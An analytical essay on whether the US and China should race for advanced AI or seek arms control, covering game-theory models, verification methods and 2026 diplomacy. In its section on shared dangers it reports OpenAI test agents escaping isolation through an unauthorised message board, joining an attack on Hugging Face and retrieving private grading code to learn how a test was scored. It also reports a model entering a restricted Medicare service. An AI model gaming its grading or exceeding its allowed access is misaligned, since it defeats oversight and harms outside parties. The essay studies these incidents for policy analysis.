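This plan is attractive because trade gives both governments a reason to agree even if they dislike each other. But an adjudicator built into an artificial hip or a car would not stop a secret military project, which is the greatest danger the essay describes. Both countries would also have to trust the adjudicator, and the essay's neutral mediator has the same problem. Friedman admits that the plan may be impossible.

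### Would the weaker side want limits?

Ferguson's argument is more conventional and more urgent. In his June 2026 paper, he calls for détente based on AI arms control, "just as Kissinger recommended". The Soviets would not discuss limits until their strategic forces had caught up with America's, but Ferguson thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. His evidence is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. For at least six months, America would have such a model and China would not. Ferguson compares this to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

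He fears that Xi will not remain passive during it. China's obvious move would be against Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could act without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging America to resist.

This danger is also Ferguson's main reason for urging American restraint, since an American lead that threatens Beijing gives it more reason to act first. He adds that America cannot afford an arms race because it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance in advanced AI to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He also wants the leading American companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

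Ferguson is more convincing about why America should hold back than about why China would agree to limits. A country that is behind has good reason to want the leader to stop, but an agreement that stops both would keep it behind. Stalin's government faced a similar choice in 1946, when America's Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy. It rejected the plan and built a bomb. Ferguson also cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so Beijing might reasonably prefer to wait.

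Other researchers' reading of the Baruch Plan also counts against him. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

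Hatz also found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations. The limitations include the problems that Kissinger and Allison saw with software and private companies, and the lack of any event that has created a consensus about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb's. Still, she defends the nuclear analogy because researchers mostly use it in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. It gives them a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, examples of what to avoid, and a reminder that serious people once considered very radical ideas.

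That is fair, but it is a rather weak defence for anyone hoping for a treaty. Truman's advisers considered giving up the bomb, and nothing came of it. More limited cooperation has a better record. Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, recalls that America developed electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and had an interest in the Soviets developing their own. Safeguards like these don't require anyone to give up a lead, and Allison reports that American security experts almost unanimously believe the country must keep its lead in AI. But such safeguards require some trust. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

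### Whether racing makes sense at all

Some critics reject the race itself. They argue mainly against Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, rather than against the essay. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept their opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

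Katzke and Futerman first argue that racing risks war. As in the argument for MAIM, rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeded, in this case because it might disable their nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America could race without this risk, and reject each. If China didn't understand what was at stake, America would have no race to win. America couldn't hide its project, because the data centres would be too large. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

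The next danger is losing control of the AI, since one that could overpower China's armed forces could overpower America's too. A decisive advantage probably also requires AI to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene, and that speed would leave less time to work out how to control it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of the project would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, although the project is supposed to protect democracy.

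Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. This is the weakest step in their paper, because whether the countries would prefer restraint depends on how large the chance is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

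An invented example illustrates this. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. If anyone races, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs each side 100, in place of the other payoffs. If both race, each wins half the time. A country can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −10 − 90p |
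| **Race** | 10 − 110p | −100p |

If its rival holds back, a country does better by racing only if 10 − 110p exceeds 4, so p must be below about 5.5 percent. If its rival races, the country does better by racing too at any p short of certainty, because holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. So below 5.5 percent racing is always the better choice, even though both countries would do better if both held back. Above 5.5 percent, each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

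How much trust it needs also depends on p. At 10 percent, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64 percent sure that its rival will. At 20 percent, it needs to be only one-third sure. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect, at least among leaders who think the danger is great. Leaders who put it at 3 percent would be tempted to cheat, and an agreement between them would hold only if each expected the other to notice cheating in time to respond. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI work, but this is doubtful because the companies aiming for superintelligence also sell chatbots.

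### A pause for the leader and the follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed model, in which one country can start ahead. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes this risk but slows the country down. Its best choice depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, the uncertainty of the contest, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, measured in units where a safe win is worth 1.

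Applying their formulas to two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation) gives three outcomes. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. If C is above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Agreement is easier when losing is less bad. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of a safe win, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 0.8, rather than 1.6.

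The result changes if one country has a lead slightly larger than the boost it would get from racing (a gap of 0.2, against a boost of 0.15). Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does. The follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because it sees a chance to overtake a careful leader. This supports Anthropic's view that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. It counts against Ferguson's view that the country behind should want limits, although the model leaves out the American attack that he thinks China has to fear.

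The 15 percent is an assumption, loosely based on surveys of experts. A more serious problem is that in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence, and if it is, nothing goes wrong. Such a pause is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, under which nobody gets superintelligence. Governments might find a moratorium much less attractive.

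Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and to the new AI safety institutes. Much of this happened before Trump returned to office. Ferguson notes that the US government has since renamed its AI Safety Institute, and that the institute's $10 million budget is less than a senior researcher at a top AI company earns.

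### Loss of control as a third risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that America could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and would leave no country the winner. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely it is, but think the possible harm is too great to ignore. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

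They concede more than Katzke and Futerman do. They doubt that a preventive war is likely, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also doubt that a ban could last, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

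Their most debatable claim is that China does not yet seem to be racing. They say they are judging by its public behaviour, which shows few signs of a race. They blame American technology companies for much of the talk of AI as a contest one country will win, and they worry that such talk could push Beijing into a race it had not chosen. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would answer that a country racing for superintelligence would probably hide it.

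Rendall and colleagues mainly recommend that countries work together on AI safety, and that America share its own findings even if nobody else does, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. This recommendation does not depend on China's intentions, and it requires less of Beijing than any treaty would. But in the invented example, research that cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 would also make racing the better choice whatever the rival did. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues with a similar result, in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. Sharing safety research is probably still worthwhile, because the two countries may race anyway and a 5 percent chance of disaster is better than a 10 percent chance, but sharing could make them less willing to agree to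 stop.

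## Where the positions part, and what events since 2024 show

Much of the argument between those who want to stay ahead of China and those who want an agreement with it depends on factual questions. They disagree about how secure America's lead is, whether an AI accident in one country would endanger the other, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether either government would accept limits. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie could only guess at most of this in 2024, but by December 2026 there was some evidence.

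### How large the lead is, and how long it lasts

Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months works only if a government knows roughly how far ahead it is. Otherwise it can't tell how much time it has to work on safety. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie held that no government could know this, and estimates made since then mostly support their view.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed by one measure. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on that autumn's talks, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. A gap of 39 points means people would prefer the American model's answer about 55 percent of the time. The article also calls this a gap of 2.7 percent, but that percentage means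 very little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which model wins.

The 55 percent is more informative, but it concerns ordinary chat, where both models may be good enough. A model that was far better at hacking might gain few votes. The ranking also omits models that outsiders can't use. Huxiu concludes that the gap has basically disappeared, but reports that in September American models still held the top six places, with seven or eight Chinese models in the top twenty. Chinese models have done better in usage than in the ranking. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, their traffic grew in a year from a minority of the total to about three times that of American models. Price probably explains much of that growth.

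The American lead looks much larger in computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His estimate fits Anthropic's figures for Huawei. But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside China would miss. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on 16 November, partly to stop such rentals.

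Anthropic's estimate of several months in models falls between the two. With estimates this far apart, Washington would not know how long it could safely slow down.

Claude Mythos Preview tests how long a lead in AI lasts. Anthropic expected others to match it within 6 to 18 months, which, counted from spring 2026, means by about autumn 2027 at the latest. At least one American rival seems to have come close early, since OpenAI's agents were breaking into a real company's systems by July 2026, though the comparison is rough because hundreds of agents took part. There is less evidence that China has come close. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, but attackers can do plenty of damage with models much weaker than Mythos. If Anthropic is right, the Mythos monopoly will last less than half as long as the atomic monopoly Ferguson compared it to.

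The essay's prediction that leading programmes would "go dark" has been partly borne out, as American labs now keep some of their strongest models to themselves. But they don't always hide what those models can do. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a well-known conjecture in computer science, and credited the core algorithm to an internal Claude model. Flyorov, by contrast, had noticed that physicists abroad had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

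China's draft export controls of 16 October would also do more to keep technology in China than to hide its existence, so they are weaker evidence of secrecy than they first appear. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. According to an AsiaOne report that month, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, they exempt whatever is already public through papers or open-source releases, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

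OpenAI has moved the other way, toward openness. On 22 November, it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text. Using this data, the independent evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. However, OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a Chinese lab cannot run the same test on its models and compare. The essay treats secrecy as a source of fear, but openness can also frighten a rival, since the lab still learns that an American competitor is speeding up.

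The prediction may fit government programmes better than companies, which need customers and investors. If the US government took over the labs, as Aschenbrenner wanted, much of this publishing would probably stop.

The two governments could determine the size of the gap by giving their best unreleased models the same tests and exchanging the scores. Bessent expects only an exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the governments don't exchange scores, outsiders could record when an American model and a Chinese model each first pass the same demanding test. If the delay stayed at about six months for years, America could keep its lead, but the lead would be too short for Anthropic's plan.

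### Whether the danger is shared

The case for an agreement holds only if AI's dangers threaten both countries, whichever one causes them, and leaders think those dangers are fairly likely (above about 5 percent in the invented example). Supporters of a lead can accept that the danger is real, as Anthropic does, but their case depends on the leading country being able to keep its own systems under control.

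The best evidence so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changing test settings and retrieving private grading code.

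The attack shows that a leading developer like OpenAI can lose track of what hundreds of agents are doing. It also shows that the first to suffer may be the developer itself and outsiders, in this case a company that had no part in the test. This supports Rendall and colleagues' claim that no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, since the next target could easily be in another country.

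The attack shows much less about superintelligence. In a full loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers can't stop them. METR's findings establish only the first. The agents were also in a hacking exercise, so breaking into computers was close to the job OpenAI had given them. Trying to learn how a test is scored is also very different from seeking power over a country. And one attack isn't enough to estimate the probability of disaster. A leader who put it at 3 percent in June could reasonably have raised that estimate in August and still preferred to race.

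Other incidents broadly fit this pattern. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Huxiu cites a British research centre that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. These totals are hard to interpret because people now use far more agents and are more alert to their misbehaviour. A rate per million hours of agents' work would be more useful.

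Even where both governments accept that AI is dangerous, they may have different dangers in mind. Bessent's main complaint is about attackers using Chinese models. Beijing presumably sees the Hugging Face case as a danger that American companies create. Each side can therefore agree that AI is risky and conclude that the other should be the one to slow down.

Incident reports would help settle this if they recorded how long a developer took to notice its agents' behaviour, whether it could stop them at once, and whether the agents did anything to avoid being stopped. Amodei's warning about a botnet can also be checked in about September 2027, when the period it covers ends.

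### What inspectors could check

An agreement needs inspectors who can find serious cheating before the cheater benefits. MAIM needs similar detection, since saboteurs must know what to sabotage. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that even distrustful states could verify some useful agreements on large-scale AI, though they would have to prepare the means of verification in advance.

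Chips are the easiest place to start because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. Smuggling would weaken the register, and so would any factory that refused to take part. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. But those images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

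To find that out, inspectors would have to check the work itself. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, a lab regularly saves a copy of the model and records a short digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if the lab later altered the copy. Inspectors then pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the training for each, and check whether they get the result the lab recorded.

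Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of a training run to check it. Suppose a lab divides a run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5 percent of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 intervals at random, or 0.6 percent of the work, would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one false interval. They could do this on sealed machines at the lab, so that the model never leaves the building.

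The calculation applies only to chips that inspectors know about, and a secret data centre produces no records for them to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore combine technical measures, such as security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them, with methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They think a system with several independent checks could eventually work, but parts of it still need research.

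Better algorithms would make inspection harder over time. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, in three years a site one-eighth the size of those that worry inspectors today would be enough. OpenAI's figures suggest that such progress may be quick. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, and would soon be visiting many ordinary businesses.

Some things would be nearly impossible to check. Someone could carry a stolen model on a few disks, or remember a new training method without writing it down. A limit on how much AI research AI may do would also be hard to enforce, because agents writing code for a better model look much like agents writing code for a bank. A promise to keep a person in charge of a weapon would be hard to enforce too. Engineers could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement with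 a software update.

The two governments would learn more from a trial than from further argument. Each could offer one data centre, have its own engineers try to hide a forbidden training run there, and see whether the other side's inspectors found it. This would test the inspection methods for known sites without requiring either country to accept any limits, but it would not solve the problem of secret sites.

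### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Restraint by agreement also requires both governments to want it. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way to check compliance. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

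Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former officials' view that such talks could help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even people who oppose any limits therefore have a reason to support talks, but Chinese officials can reason the same way, so both sides will be careful about what they reveal.

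A near miss earlier that spring was a much better argument for talking. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, people were involved at every step and still nearly boarded the ship, stopping because one of them checked the chatbot's work.

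CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither government has said that the events were connected. The talks excluded export controls on chips, the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count. The session was part of a round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

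Trump and Xi then approved the plan at their Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said "in November". Both also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In a case like the cargo ship's, military communication might well be more useful than the AI incident channel.

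The incident channel lacks most of what it needs to work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents it should be used for. EconoTimes found that by 17 November the governments had not said who would staff it or what should happen after a warning. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake the other's accident for an attack.

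Some people in Beijing seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents each must report and how soon. It also called for consequences for a country that fails to report. That goes further than anything Bessent has described publicly, though a commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government.

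It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. But five days later, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

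Bessent was more specific. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The first promise would cover every drone, but the second might cover only the start of a large attack. China's account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither promise, only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep AI "under human control". Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The new promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made, but it is less firmly established, because both governments put the earlier one in writing.

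None of this limits what either country may build. Talking is easy for a government, but reporting an incident is harder because it means promptly telling a rival about an embarrassing failure. The two countries have agreed to do that only in principle. A binding limit would require them to give up something they want, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent says that American labs must keep their lead, and the new chip controls came three days before the summit.

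The first serious accident after the channel opens will show whether it works. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Washington warned Beijing within hours, the two governments would have done more than talk. A written limit that stopped one of them from training or using a model it already wanted would be evidence of real restraint. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
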